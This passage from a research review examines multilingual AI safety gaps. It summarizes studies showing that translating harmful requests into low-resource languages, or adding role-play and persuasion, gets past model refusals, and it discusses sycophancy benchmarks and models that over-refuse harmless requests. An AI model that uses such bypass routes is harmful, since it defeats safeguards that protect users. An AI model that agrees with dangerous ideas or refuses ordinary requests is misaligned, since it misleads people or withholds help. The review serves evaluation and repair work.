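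Government bodies from eight countries and the European Union found smaller differences in a test led by Singapore, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including Telugu, Farsi, Malay, French and Japanese. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, and human reviewers made the final decision on whether each answer was safe and relevant. Both models stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of their English results in every language. Safeguards did slightly worse outside English, in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese as well as in Swahili, and were weakest against jailbreaks. In Swahili, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

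Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports far larger gaps for West African languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English but only 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, which has about two million speakers. These figures are much less reliable than the others. Faruna tested only 14 requests per language, so a single answer changes a rate by seven points. The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages used role-play, folklore or history, which could have lowered refusals in any language. Faruna also counted refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", which would miss most refusals written in Hausa. Some of the gap is real, however, because the study documents one harmful answer in each of the four languages to a request that the model had refused in English.

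The widest and least reassuring survey is *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), which tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For each model, it measured the share of requests handled safely in English that got an unsafe answer in translation. The average share ranged from 21.9 percent for the best model to 44.4 percent for the worst. The failures were concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same for every model.

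The study is probably older than its date of October 2026 suggests. Eleven months earlier, Welo Data (2025), a company that sells multilingual training data, announced a test of ten models in 79 languages. Its *Global Security Blind Spots* has almost the same title as Migone's paper. The two seem very likely to be the same study, which would mean the models date from 2025 or before. Welo Data would profit if AI companies decided they needed more data in these languages, which is a reason to look closely at how the study measured the problem.

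### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different languages and models. A language gap of zero in Bengali and one of 87 points in Tajik can both be correct, particularly when the first was measured on GPT-5.2 and the second on a small free model released more than a year earlier. The way a test counts failures also greatly affects its results.

Migone's bypass rate leaves out every request that already got an unsafe answer in English. This is meant to separate harm that translation adds from harm that was there before, but random variation alone can raise the rate. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to a random 10 percent of requests in every language. Out of 1,000 requests in English, it handles about 900 safely. When those 900 are translated into Hausa, it gives unsafe answers to about 90 of them, so its bypass rate is about 10 percent even though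 it is exactly as safe in Hausa as in English. Repeating the same 900 requests in English would also produce about 90 unsafe answers.

Real models are more consistent than this, so the effect is usually smaller. It could account for part of Migone's figures but not all of them, because a model would need an unsafe response rate of at least 22 to 44 percent in English to reach them by chance. The measure also ignores requests that succeed in English but are refused in translation. Grok was safer in Bengali than in English, yet it would have a positive bypass rate if even a few of the requests it refused in English succeeded in Bengali. Migone acknowledges that the measure is delicate. When Migone applied its condition in three different ways to the same responses, nine of the ten models changed rank.

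Poor translation is a second source of error. One MultiJail request about hot-wiring a car was mistranslated as a request about warming one up, which is harmless to answer. Native speakers who checked 945 of MultiJail's translations for Zhang and colleagues found notable faults or worse in 11 percent, even though human translators had produced them. Bad translations explained only about 1 percent of the variation in how much harder particular requests were to handle safely in particular languages, so they badly distort only a few results. The problem is likely to be worse across 78 low-resource languages. Migone concedes that the languages with the highest bypass rates also tend to be those where translation failed, but reports that differences between models remained after every correction.

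Some of MultiJail's English originals are faulty too. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model rate all 315 and found that 45 were harmless or mostly harmless. One came from a person who wanted to stop criminals from using their credit card, and the test counts refusing this request as safe.

Instead of refusing or giving a harmful answer, a model may ramble, change the subject or produce nonsense. This happens far more often in languages it handles poorly. In *Lost in Translation?* (2026), clear refusals and harmful answers together made up only 44.0 percent of responses in Gujarati and 42.5 percent in Kannada. A test's result can depend on whether it counts the rest as safe. In an extreme case, the small model from *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, described earlier, gave no unsafe answers in Hausa because its Hausa was too poor. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual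 Alignment Failure* (2026) raises the same problem and adds that refusal tests miss sycophancy, where a model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption.

A model can also score well by refusing too much. In tests in English and Korean, Lee and colleagues found that Solar Open, a South Korean model, gave relatively little harmful help but refused about 19 percent of harmless requests, the highest rate of any model they tested. MultiJail has no matching set of harmless requests, so a gap near zero could mean either that a company has trained its model to recognise harmful requests in Swahili or that the model refuses anything in Swahili that looks slightly suspicious.

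Finally, many tests ask each question only once. Zhang and colleagues found that models answer less consistently in low-resource languages, so a single run is least reliable in the languages where researchers most need an accurate figure. In a simulation they ran to decide how many runs to use, one underlying trait explained 24 percent of the variation in results from a single run and 73 percent when they combined ten runs.

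### Repairing the gap or learning the test

MultiJail's requests have been public since 2023. A company could have used them in training, or bought safety data only for the test's ten languages. Its models would then do well on the test without being safer in other languages, such as Hausa.

The range of languages in public tests makes it a serious possibility that companies work only on the failures outsiders can see. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers on multilingual safety and classified languages by how much digital material they have. It found that 89.7 percent of the datasets included at least one language from the class with the most material, while only 7.7 percent included one from the class with the least. Chinese, French and Italian appeared most often. A company that worked only on visible failures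 would have little reason to work on rarely tested languages, and we would expect it to leave large failures like those in Tajik, Bashkir and Yoruba.

But the evidence does not show that companies trained their models for MultiJail in particular. At least seven developers now have a model with a gap of 1.5 points or less in either direction, and it seems more likely that their models have generally become better at languages than that all of them trained on the same 315 requests. Qwen-3.5-27B's clean record on direct answers in Igbo and Haitian Creole is hard to attribute to training for a test, since few safety tests include either language. The failures outside MultiJail come mostly from models that did not do well on MultiJail or were not tested on it in these studies.

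Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by using XSafety, but that test has also been public since 2023. A more convincing experiment would translate one new set of requests into Bengali, Swahili, Hausa, Tajik and Igbo, have native speakers correct the translations, give them to the leading closed models, and use the same judge for all the responses. If the gap stayed near zero in Bengali and Swahili but was wide in the other languages at a similar level of fluency, that would suggest companies had worked only on the languages that public tests cover. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports at most the conclusion that leading companies have largely closed the gap in MultiJail's languages and may not have done so in smaller ones.

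The change since 2023 was a spillover from work done for other customers if it came from better general ability, or a response to publicity if it came from preparation for public tests. In neither case did it follow from a large rise in what Javanese speakers pay.

### What refusals reveal about revenue

The MultiJail results are evidence against the strong version of the revenue claim. OpenAI and Anthropic earn little from speakers of Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, yet their models are about as safe in those languages as in high-resource ones. The same is true of DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Llama 4, which anyone can download. The results don't fully refute the claim, because they don't show that the companies paid for an expensive fix. If safety training in English carried over to Bengali by itself, the companies may have spent nothing extra on Bengali speakers.

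The weak version of the claim would explain the weak safeguards in Tajik, Yoruba, Hausa and Igala, but so would difficulty, because these languages also have little text. Both explanations also fit the order of the four West African languages in Faruna's test. Gemini refused most often in Yoruba, which has the most text online of the four and is also the main language of the area around Lagos, Nigeria's commercial centre.

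Languages with little text but richer speakers help to separate difficulty from revenue as explanations. Most Bashkir speakers live in Russia, where average incomes are several times those in Nigeria, yet Qwen2.5-14B was less safe in Bashkir than in Yoruba. GPT-3.5 had a markedly higher unsafe response rate in Irish than in English, even though Ireland is one of the world's richest countries. Both cases support difficulty, but not decisively, because nearly all Irish speakers can use English and most Bashkir speakers can use Russian. A company that neglects their languages therefore loses hardly any revenue from them, as with the Nigerians who write to chatbots in English.

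Japanese is a better test of the effect of wealth alone, because most people in Japan use Japanese with chatbots and many can afford to pay. The joint test found that safeguards were also slightly weaker in Japanese than in English. This counts against the idea that a rich market is enough to bring safeguards up to the English standard. It is weaker evidence about the two developers' priorities, because both offered open models that people could run without paying them.

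Results for Korean are more mixed. In the main part of their study, Lee and colleagues gave 14 models 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean. Without jailbreaks, the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while five open models complied 6 points more often. This is consistent with the claim that revenue affects which failures get fixed, since the three companies sell access to their models and South Korea is a wealthy market. Two Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2, were also stricter in Korean, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, but two others, K-EXAONE and Solar Open, showed almost no difference.

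However, the models were also stricter with harmless requests, refusing them up to twice as often in Korean. These refusals serve paying customers poorly, so a company that wanted to earn more in South Korea would try to reduce them. Some of the apparent extra protection may therefore come from models handling an unfamiliar language badly.

Evidence from companies that depend on a local market is mixed in India too. The Indian company Sarvam built Sarvam-M with Indian languages in mind. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested it and two small foreign models with requests that used persuasion to get past safeguards, and all three gave harmful answers 70 to 78 percent of the time on average. Sarvam-M refused outright 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.9 and 9.3 percent for the other two. Sarvam's greater interest in Indian customers may have helped a little, but it did not produce strong safeguards.

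Grok creates a different problem for the revenue claim, because it was least safe in English, the language in which its maker has most to earn. Some of its customers may want a model that rarely refuses requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently, and a company could well lean further towards helpfulness in the language most of its customers use. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions will not cancel a subscription because the model provided them. The wish to keep subscribers therefore gives a company little reason to strengthen its safeguards against such requests in any language, and may give it a reason to relax them.

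Accidental exposure is a better test of how companies treat low-revenue customers, but most of these studies measure it poorly. They usually start from requests written in English, so they cover dangers that an English speaker would think of. A list translated from English would not include a question about *shinkafar bera*, the rat poison that OpenAI's model mistook for a locust. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude in their review that translated English tests do not adequately represent harms rooted in a local culture, and that African languages have fewer safety tests than languages from other regions.

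## Answer quality, price and care for speakers of smaller languages

If companies first fix the faults that threaten their revenue, faults that hurt only low-revenue customers will last longest. Examples include a chatbot giving bad medical advice in Zulu or agreeing with a dangerous idea in Khmer.

### Agreeing with a dangerous idea

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* measured sycophancy, or going along with a user who is wrong, in six open models and 38 languages. Nineteen of the languages are high-resource and 14 are low-resource, such as Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The researchers call the remaining five, which include Khmer, Lao and Burmese, "zero-shot" languages, because companies' post-training data contains almost nothing in them. The researchers gave each model 150 items on each of 33 topics in every language, or 188,100 items per model.

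The models didn't write any answers. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that went along with the user and one that refused or disagreed, then calculated how probable the model found each of them. A model divides text into pieces called tokens. For a prompt x and a reply y made of N tokens, the score is

S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

which is the average log-probability of each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the average stops a reply from winning just because it is short. The model counts as sycophantic on an item if the agreeable reply scores higher. This works even for a model that is too weak to write a coherent sentence in Khmer.

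| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Dangerous topics got no extra protection. Qwen preferred the agreeable reply more often in zero-shot than in high-resource languages, by 18.2 points on neutral topics such as entertainment and by 19.8 points on dangerous ones such as illegal activities and drug use. In languages like Khmer and Lao, several models preferred the agreeable reply on dangerous topics more than 70 percent of the time.

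These rates are hard to interpret because a model that can't read Khmer has to guess between the two replies, which gives a rate of about 50 percent. Three of the six models scored between 55 and 58 percent in the zero-shot languages, so much of the increase may come from incomprehension rather than a tendency to agree with the user. Guessing doesn't explain rates above 70 percent, although a model might favour one reply for its wording alone. Users are badly served either way, but a model that doesn't understand Khmer needs more Khmer text, whereas one that understands it and still agrees with the user needs better post-training.

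Sarvam-M's results fit the revenue explanation quite well. Its maker depends on Indian customers, and the model was slightly less sycophantic in the low-resource languages, which include several Indian ones, than in the high-resource languages. It was among the worst models in the zero-shot languages. But Google's Gemma 3 also had almost no gap in the low-resource group, and Google gives that model away. The researchers attribute both models' results to their training data and tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. They call the results causal evidence for the tokenizers' role, but that claim is too strong because a company that adapts its tokenizer to Hindi usually also trains on more Hindi.

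The study covers only small models, partly because companies don't disclose the probabilities it needs from their closed models. The researchers argue that small models are what people with poor internet connections and cheap devices will use.

### Medical answers

Tests of medical knowledge include the leading closed models. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether one medical statement follows from another. A group of 23 physicians and other medical experts checked 1,000 items in each of nine languages, and two of them reviewed each translation. The study compared six higher-resource languages with three lower-resource ones: Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

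The five closed models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, lost only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points in the lower-resource languages, where they got 79 to 84 percent right. No open model got more than 60 percent right in those languages. Among open models of similar overall accuracy, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B lost 26.8 points and Google's Gemma-3-27B lost 9.7. Three models with medical training lost 13.6 to 20.8 points, so medical training didn't make up for weak Swahili or Zulu.

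Ten of the models also wrote free-text answers, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both. All eight open models scored lower in the lower-resource languages. Across the ten models, 10.3 percent of English answers scored below 3, compared with 47.2 percent in Swahili and 59.7 percent in Zulu. The most common problem was medical terminology, which affected half of the Swahili answers and nearly two thirds of the Zulu ones. The judge gave a low safety score to 16.6 percent of answers in Swahili and 22.5 percent in Zulu.

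A single wrong term can hurt someone. Tech Policy Press' *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms* cites an international scientific panel on AI, which reported that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

HealMed's questions were first written in English, so they miss some of what patients elsewhere need to know. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how people with diabetes should manage their medicines while fasting. Of 138 answers in each language, 19 in Arabic and 11 in English were harmful or contradicted medical guidelines. This difference could be due to chance, and ChatGPT did better in Arabic than in English. Arabic is also a high-resource language, so these results are weak evidence about answers in Hausa, which many fasting Muslims speak.

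The best closed models now answer medical questions in Swahili and Zulu nearly as well as in English, which goes against the prediction that purely local faults will persist. As with refusals, the improvement may come from better general ability rather than from money spent on these languages.

### Replies to people in crisis

Very few published tests measure how models reply to suicidal users in low-resource languages, and most of the good evidence is in English. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 English conversations with user messages written by clinicians. The best model met 88.4 percent of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4 percent, while clinicians' own replies met 98.7 percent. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it still left out at least one step the clinicians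 wanted for directing the person to help.

Companies have worked on this fault. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56 percent for Opus 4.1. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found newer models far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. Anthropic doesn't break its results down by language, so readers can't tell from them whether Hausa speakers benefited as much as English speakers.

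The closest studies in other languages measured something slightly different. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) tested whether models could detect depression and suicidal thoughts in texts in six languages, including Bengali and Thai, but not how they would reply. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) found that models underestimated the severity of depression more often when prompted in Chinese than in English. Chinese has an enormous amount of text and many speakers with money, so a lack of either can't explain that result. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave ten models 6,000 prompts about health, caste, religion and other subjects in 12 South Asian languages, and found that the safety judgments agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. Wysa, which makes a mental health chatbot, has announced a test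 of replies about suicide and self-harm in 20 languages, ten of them Indian.

A good reply to someone in crisis also has to include a helpline number that works where they live. Polish researchers found that many mental health chatbots gave American crisis numbers to users who hadn't said where they were. Even when users named a country, only slightly more than half of the chatbots gave the right local number, Science in Poland reported. This fault is cheap to fix, and Anthropic has addressed it well beyond its richest markets. When a filter detects signs of suicidal thoughts on Claude.ai, a banner directs the user to help from a network that covers more than 170 countries. That is evidence against the claim that revenue alone decides which failures get fixed, although a Hausa speaker will see the banner only if the filter detects distress in Hausa.

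### Accuracy in cheaper models

General knowledge tests cover many more languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists results for 15 of them, from a translated set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. The table shows seven of these languages, with each result given as a percentage of the same model's score in English.

| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
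|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Indonesian | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Korean | 97.0% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Hindi | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, has the largest drop from its English score in every language tested. It scores 1.9 percent lower in Spanish than in English, and 13 percent lower in Yoruba. The gap may feel larger to users than it looks in these figures. If Haiku got 90 percent of the questions right in English, it would get about 78 percent right in Yoruba, and its wrong answers would more than double, from 10 to about 22 in every hundred. Anthropic ran the tests at the highest effort setting, which uses more computing power, so people on cheap or free plans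 may well see a wider gap.

A user's income can affect answer quality even if a company never compares languages by revenue. If a company keeps its strongest model for subscribers, everyone else gets a weaker one, and the drop in quality is larger in Yoruba than in Spanish. A poor Yoruba speaker in Lagos therefore gets worse answers than a richer one who subscribes.

The pattern is less clear across open models. In *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models in 61 languages and found that the gap with English didn't shrink consistently as models got bigger. For example, on a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a short passage, the smallest Qwen2.5 model averaged 20.5 points below its English score across languages, the model with 7 billion parameters 36.9 points below, and the one with 72 billion 28.8 points below. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in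 a model, and more of them make it costlier to run.) The smallest model's gap was narrow only because it did poorly overall, averaging 29.4 percent when guessing would give 25. Han and colleagues conclude that the gap begins to close only when a model nears the maximum score in English.

The newest closed model they tested was OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and performance has improved a great deal since. In October 2025, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* put performance in Yoruba at 78.9 percent of performance in English for Claude Opus 4 and 46.1 percent for Haiku 3.5. That table used a different translation of the questions, so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, Anthropic's cheap model now has a smaller gap in Yoruba than its strongest listed model had then, so poorer users may eventually get a good model, but later than richer users.

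Translated questions can also make a model look better than it is. A Yoruba version of an American exam tests whether the model can use Yoruba, but not what it knows about Nigeria. For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers wrote 500 new questions in each of 31 languages about subjects familiar to speakers of that language. The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered only 34.4 percent correctly on average and scored almost 35 points lower in its worst language than in its best. For some models and languages, switching between local and translated questions changed the score by more than 20 points. These models are old, but Anthropic's table still uses translated questions.

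### What a sentence costs

Language can also affect the price, because companies charge software developers by the token. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or part of a letter. Before training a model, its makers build a list of tokens from sequences that occur often in a sample of text. English usually dominates that sample, so most common English words get a token of their own, while words in other languages break into several.

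A language's script also affects how many tokens its text needs. Computers store an English letter as one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter as two and a Chinese character as three, according to a page from the University of New Mexico. If a tokenizer has no entry for a sequence, it falls back on smaller pieces, so a short word in a rare script can become many tokens. Script is not the only factor, however. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet with added marks, had the highest ratio of tokens to English of any language it tested on GPT-4o's tokenizer.

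The same content costs more to process in languages that take more tokens. It costs $1.46 to have GPT-5 read a million English words, according to a software developer's measurements in *Tokens per word GPT-5 vs Claude vs GPT-4 measured across 7 languages*. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, which GPT-5 also uses, the same content takes 1.56 times as many tokens in Bengali, so it would cost about $2.28. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that N'Ko, a script for several West African languages, takes 8.92 times as many tokens as English on that tokenizer, which makes the cost about $13. These figures are rough because they combine measurements from different texts.

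Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap between English and many other languages. In 2023, *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* found that the tokenizer behind ChatGPT and GPT-4 needed about three times as many tokens for Arabic as for English, and up to 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Russian passage that took 28 tokens on GPT-4 takes 14 on GPT-5. Across 20 African languages, the average ratio to English is 3.31 on the older OpenAI tokenizer and 2.38 on Google's Gemma 4, which lowers the cost by 28 percent. For languages in the Ethiopic script, the saving is over 70 percent. But N'Ko has a ratio of 8.92 on OpenAI's newer tokenizer, and every African language in the study still costs more than English on every tokenizer.

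Open models don't necessarily help speakers of smaller languages. Qwen2.5 and Mistral need about 4.5 times as many tokens for Bengali as for English. Someone who runs one of these models at home pays no fee, but the computer has to do more work for Bengali. The model can also take in less Bengali text at once, because the limit is measured in tokens (*The Invisible Language Tax*, 2026).

If a developer pays by the token for a service in Bengali, these extra tokens bring the company more money for the same content, although they also require more computing. If a user pays nothing, the company bears the extra cost itself. A free user who writes in N'Ko is therefore even less profitable than one who writes in English and sees the same advertisements. This cost gives a company some reason to improve its tokenizer for languages with many free users, such as Hindi and Bengali, but hardly any reason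 to do so for N'Ko.

These costs also affect languages spoken in wealthy countries. In the developer's measurements, Claude Opus 4.8 costs 85 percent more per word in German than in English. That is partly because German words are long and carry more meaning, but a company that chose its tokenizer based on revenue alone probably wouldn't leave German so much more expensive.

### Whether income is the cause

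Even before ChatGPT, the languages of richer people received more attention from researchers. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2022), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, worked out a way to measure how well technology serves the world as a whole. They gave each language l a utility u_l between 0 and 1, which is a system's performance in that language divided by the best performance possible. They then took a weighted average:

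M = Σ d_l · u_l, where d_l = n_l^τ / Σ n_k^τ.

Here n_l is the number of people who speak the language, and the sum in the denominator runs over all languages. The exponent τ sets how much the number of speakers affects a language's weight. When τ is 1, each language is weighted in proportion to its speakers, and when τ is 0, all languages are weighted equally.

Weighting languages by their speakers' total income, rather than by the number of speakers, shows how the same technology looks to a seller. Suppose one language has 50 million speakers who each earn $40,000 a year, and its utility is 0.9. Another has 150 million speakers who each earn $2,000 a year, and its utility is 0.3. The average utility is 0.60 if the languages are weighted equally, 0.45 if they are weighted by number of speakers, and 0.82 if they are weighted by income. Raising utility in the second language helps three times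 as many people as an equal increase in the first, but the increase in the first counts more than six times as much when weighted by income.

Blasi and colleagues also found that the approximate economic output of a language's speakers predicts how many research papers deal with the language better than the number of speakers does. This is probably the best-known evidence that money influences which languages get attention, but it concerns published research, much of it from universities, which don't sell chatbots. Rich countries also have more universities, whose researchers often study their own languages.

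AI use also rises with income. In September 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index reported that Israel's share of Claude use was about seven times its share of the world's working-age population, while India's was about a quarter of its population share and Nigeria's about a fifth. A country with 1 percent more income per person had about 0.7 percent more use per person. Microsoft estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1 percent in the Global South.

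None of this shows that companies neglect a language because its speakers are poor. Past wealth helped determine how much text each language has online, so models would probably be more accurate in rich countries' languages even if companies ignored how much they earned from each language. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that models do better in African languages with more data. Gaining paying customers today wouldn't make models more accurate in a language unless the money led someone to collect more text in it.

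Low revenue may also be partly a result of poor answers, since a chatbot that answers badly in a language will attract few users who speak it. Microsoft researchers found in 2025 that countries where low-resource languages predominate had about 20 percent fewer AI users than expected given their income and other circumstances.

A fairer test compares languages that have plenty of text but whose speakers have different incomes. South Korea's income per person is roughly seven times Indonesia's, yet Haiku 5.5 scores 97.0 percent of its English result in Korean and 97.1 percent in Indonesian. The older Haiku 3.5 also did slightly better in Indonesian. In HealMed, the 14 models lost 5.9 points in Thai, compared with 6.1 in Japanese and 6.5 in Chinese, although Thailand is much poorer than Japan. If revenue had a strong effect of its own on accuracy, the models should have done much better in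 Korean and Japanese than in Indonesian and Thai.

Among languages with little text, income is no better a predictor. South Africa is several times richer per person than Tanzania or Kenya, but the models in HealMed lost 28.9 points in Zulu and only 15.4 in Swahili. The comparison is imperfect because South Africa is very unequal and many Zulu speakers who could afford a subscription can also use English. A better test would be a language whose speakers became richer while the amount of text in it stayed the same. If a company's models then improved faster in that language than in others with as little text, revenue would be the likelier explanation.

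## What repair costs and which languages the labs test

Income is a poor predictor of how well models handle a language. Difficulty fits the evidence better, but it is a good explanation only if the repair is hard. If a company knows about a gap that is easy to fix and doesn't fix it, the company's priorities are the more likely cause. Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how hard it is to repair weak refusals in low-resource languages.

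### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a dangerous request in Burmese may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases. To find out which happens, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, examined the internals of three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The six low-resource languages, each with less than 0.1 percent of the collection, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

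On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in a middle group that included Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and 43.9 percent in the low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8 percent of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Aziz and colleagues recorded these at the last token of each prompt. They averaged the activations over harmful prompts (μ_H) and over harmless prompts (μ_N), took the difference, and scaled it to a length of one:

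v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖.

The result, which they call the harmfulness direction, points from the typical harmless prompt towards the typical harmful one. A new prompt x with activations h(x) then gets a harmfulness score,

s(x) = h(x) · v,

which is higher the further the prompt lies in that direction. They calculated v from high-resource languages alone and checked that it affects what the models do. When they removed the part of the activations that lay along v, refusals of harmful requests in those languages fell almost to zero in Qwen and below 15 percent in Gemma and Llama.

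They then scored the low-resource prompts on the same direction. In most languages, including some where the model rarely refused, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a better than 85 percent chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one. This suggests the models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall than those in languages like English, often below the range in which the models refuse. Adding a multiple of v to the activations restored many of the refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger multiple.

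This shows that many of the failures happen even though the models already contain the information they need to refuse. It doesn't show that the models fully understand Burmese, because a few familiar words, such as those for a bomb or a drug, might be enough to raise the score.

### Sixty-four examples per language

Aziz and colleagues used this finding to build a repair that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They trained a simple classifier on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each high-resource language, using ten directions instead of one. For each low-resource language they added 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, mainly to set the score at which the classifier calls a prompt harmful. When the classifier calls a prompt harmful, the program adds λv to the model's activations, where λ is a fixed amount calculated from scores in the high-resource languages. Otherwise, it removes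 the part of the activations along v, which makes a refusal less likely.

The table gives the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused, averaged over the six low-resource languages. A model that refused everything would score zero.

| Model | Before repair | Repair with high-resource data only | Repair with 64 added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
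| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the added examples, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent across the three models, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8 to 12.7 percent. Gemma did particularly well in Burmese, where its refusals rose from 54.9 to 85.1 percent for harmful requests and from 3.8 to 5.8 percent for harmless ones. Scores on a general knowledge test in four of the languages hardly changed, and replies took at most about 2 percent longer.

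Some results were much worse. In Sinhala, Qwen refused far more harmful requests than before, but its refusals of harmless ones also rose, from 11.6 to 25.6 percent. In Amharic, it still refused only 32.2 percent of harmful requests. When the repair used no low-resource data, Llama's refusals of harmful requests in Swahili fell from 38.6 to 29.0 percent. This probably happened because the repair weakens the signal that might have led to a refusal whenever the classifier mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one.

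All these rates depend on an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human reviewers on 92.5 percent of a sample of 600 replies and tended to overcount refusals. The method also has no reported results on large models. Aziz and colleagues say that it does not replace multilingual safety training, and they do not promise that it will withstand deliberate jailbreaks. Only the company that owns a closed model can apply the method to it, because outsiders have no access to the activations.

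Even so, 64 examples are very few. The small Hausa model described earlier was fine-tuned on 3,000 hand-corrected translations. If a translator needed ten minutes for each example, 64 would take about 11 hours. Repairing the fault in the earlier worked example kept only $12,000 a year in income, but that might well justify 11 hours of translation if the company had already paid for the engineering that all languages share.

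The cost may fall further because examples in one language can help in others. For Gemma, a classifier given examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well in the other five. Llama's classifier lost much more accuracy outside the language of its examples, so a company couldn't count on this saving for every model.

Checking the repair takes more work than making it, and for a cheap repair like this one, testing could cost more than the repair itself. Aziz and colleagues tested each language with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, nearly 17 times as many as the repair needed. Someone who reads the language still has to confirm that the judge is right.

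### When the training signal is a coin toss

In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper led from Pennsylvania State University, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) locate the problem much earlier, in pretraining, where a model learns from huge amounts of general text. Their argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of post-training. A second model, called the reward model, learns from people's judgments to score answers, and the company then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. They report that reward models pick the better of two answers 63 to 66 percent of the time in high-resource languages but 49 to 50 percent of the time in low-resource ones, about the same as random guessing. In low-resource languages, they argue, the main model therefore gets no useful guidance, however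 much computing power the company uses.

They also compare Meta's Llama 2 before and after safety training. Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers 77.4 percent of the time in high-resource languages and 80.4 percent in low-resource ones. Afterwards, the rates were 35.6 and 57.0 percent. The training therefore created most of the gap, because it lowered the rate by 42 points in high-resource languages and by 23 points in low-resource ones.

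These numbers come mainly from a single 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, which Lucas and colleagues say others should replicate in more languages. Llama 2 dates from 2023. The figures reasonably explain how the gap arose, but they are weak evidence about the models companies train now.

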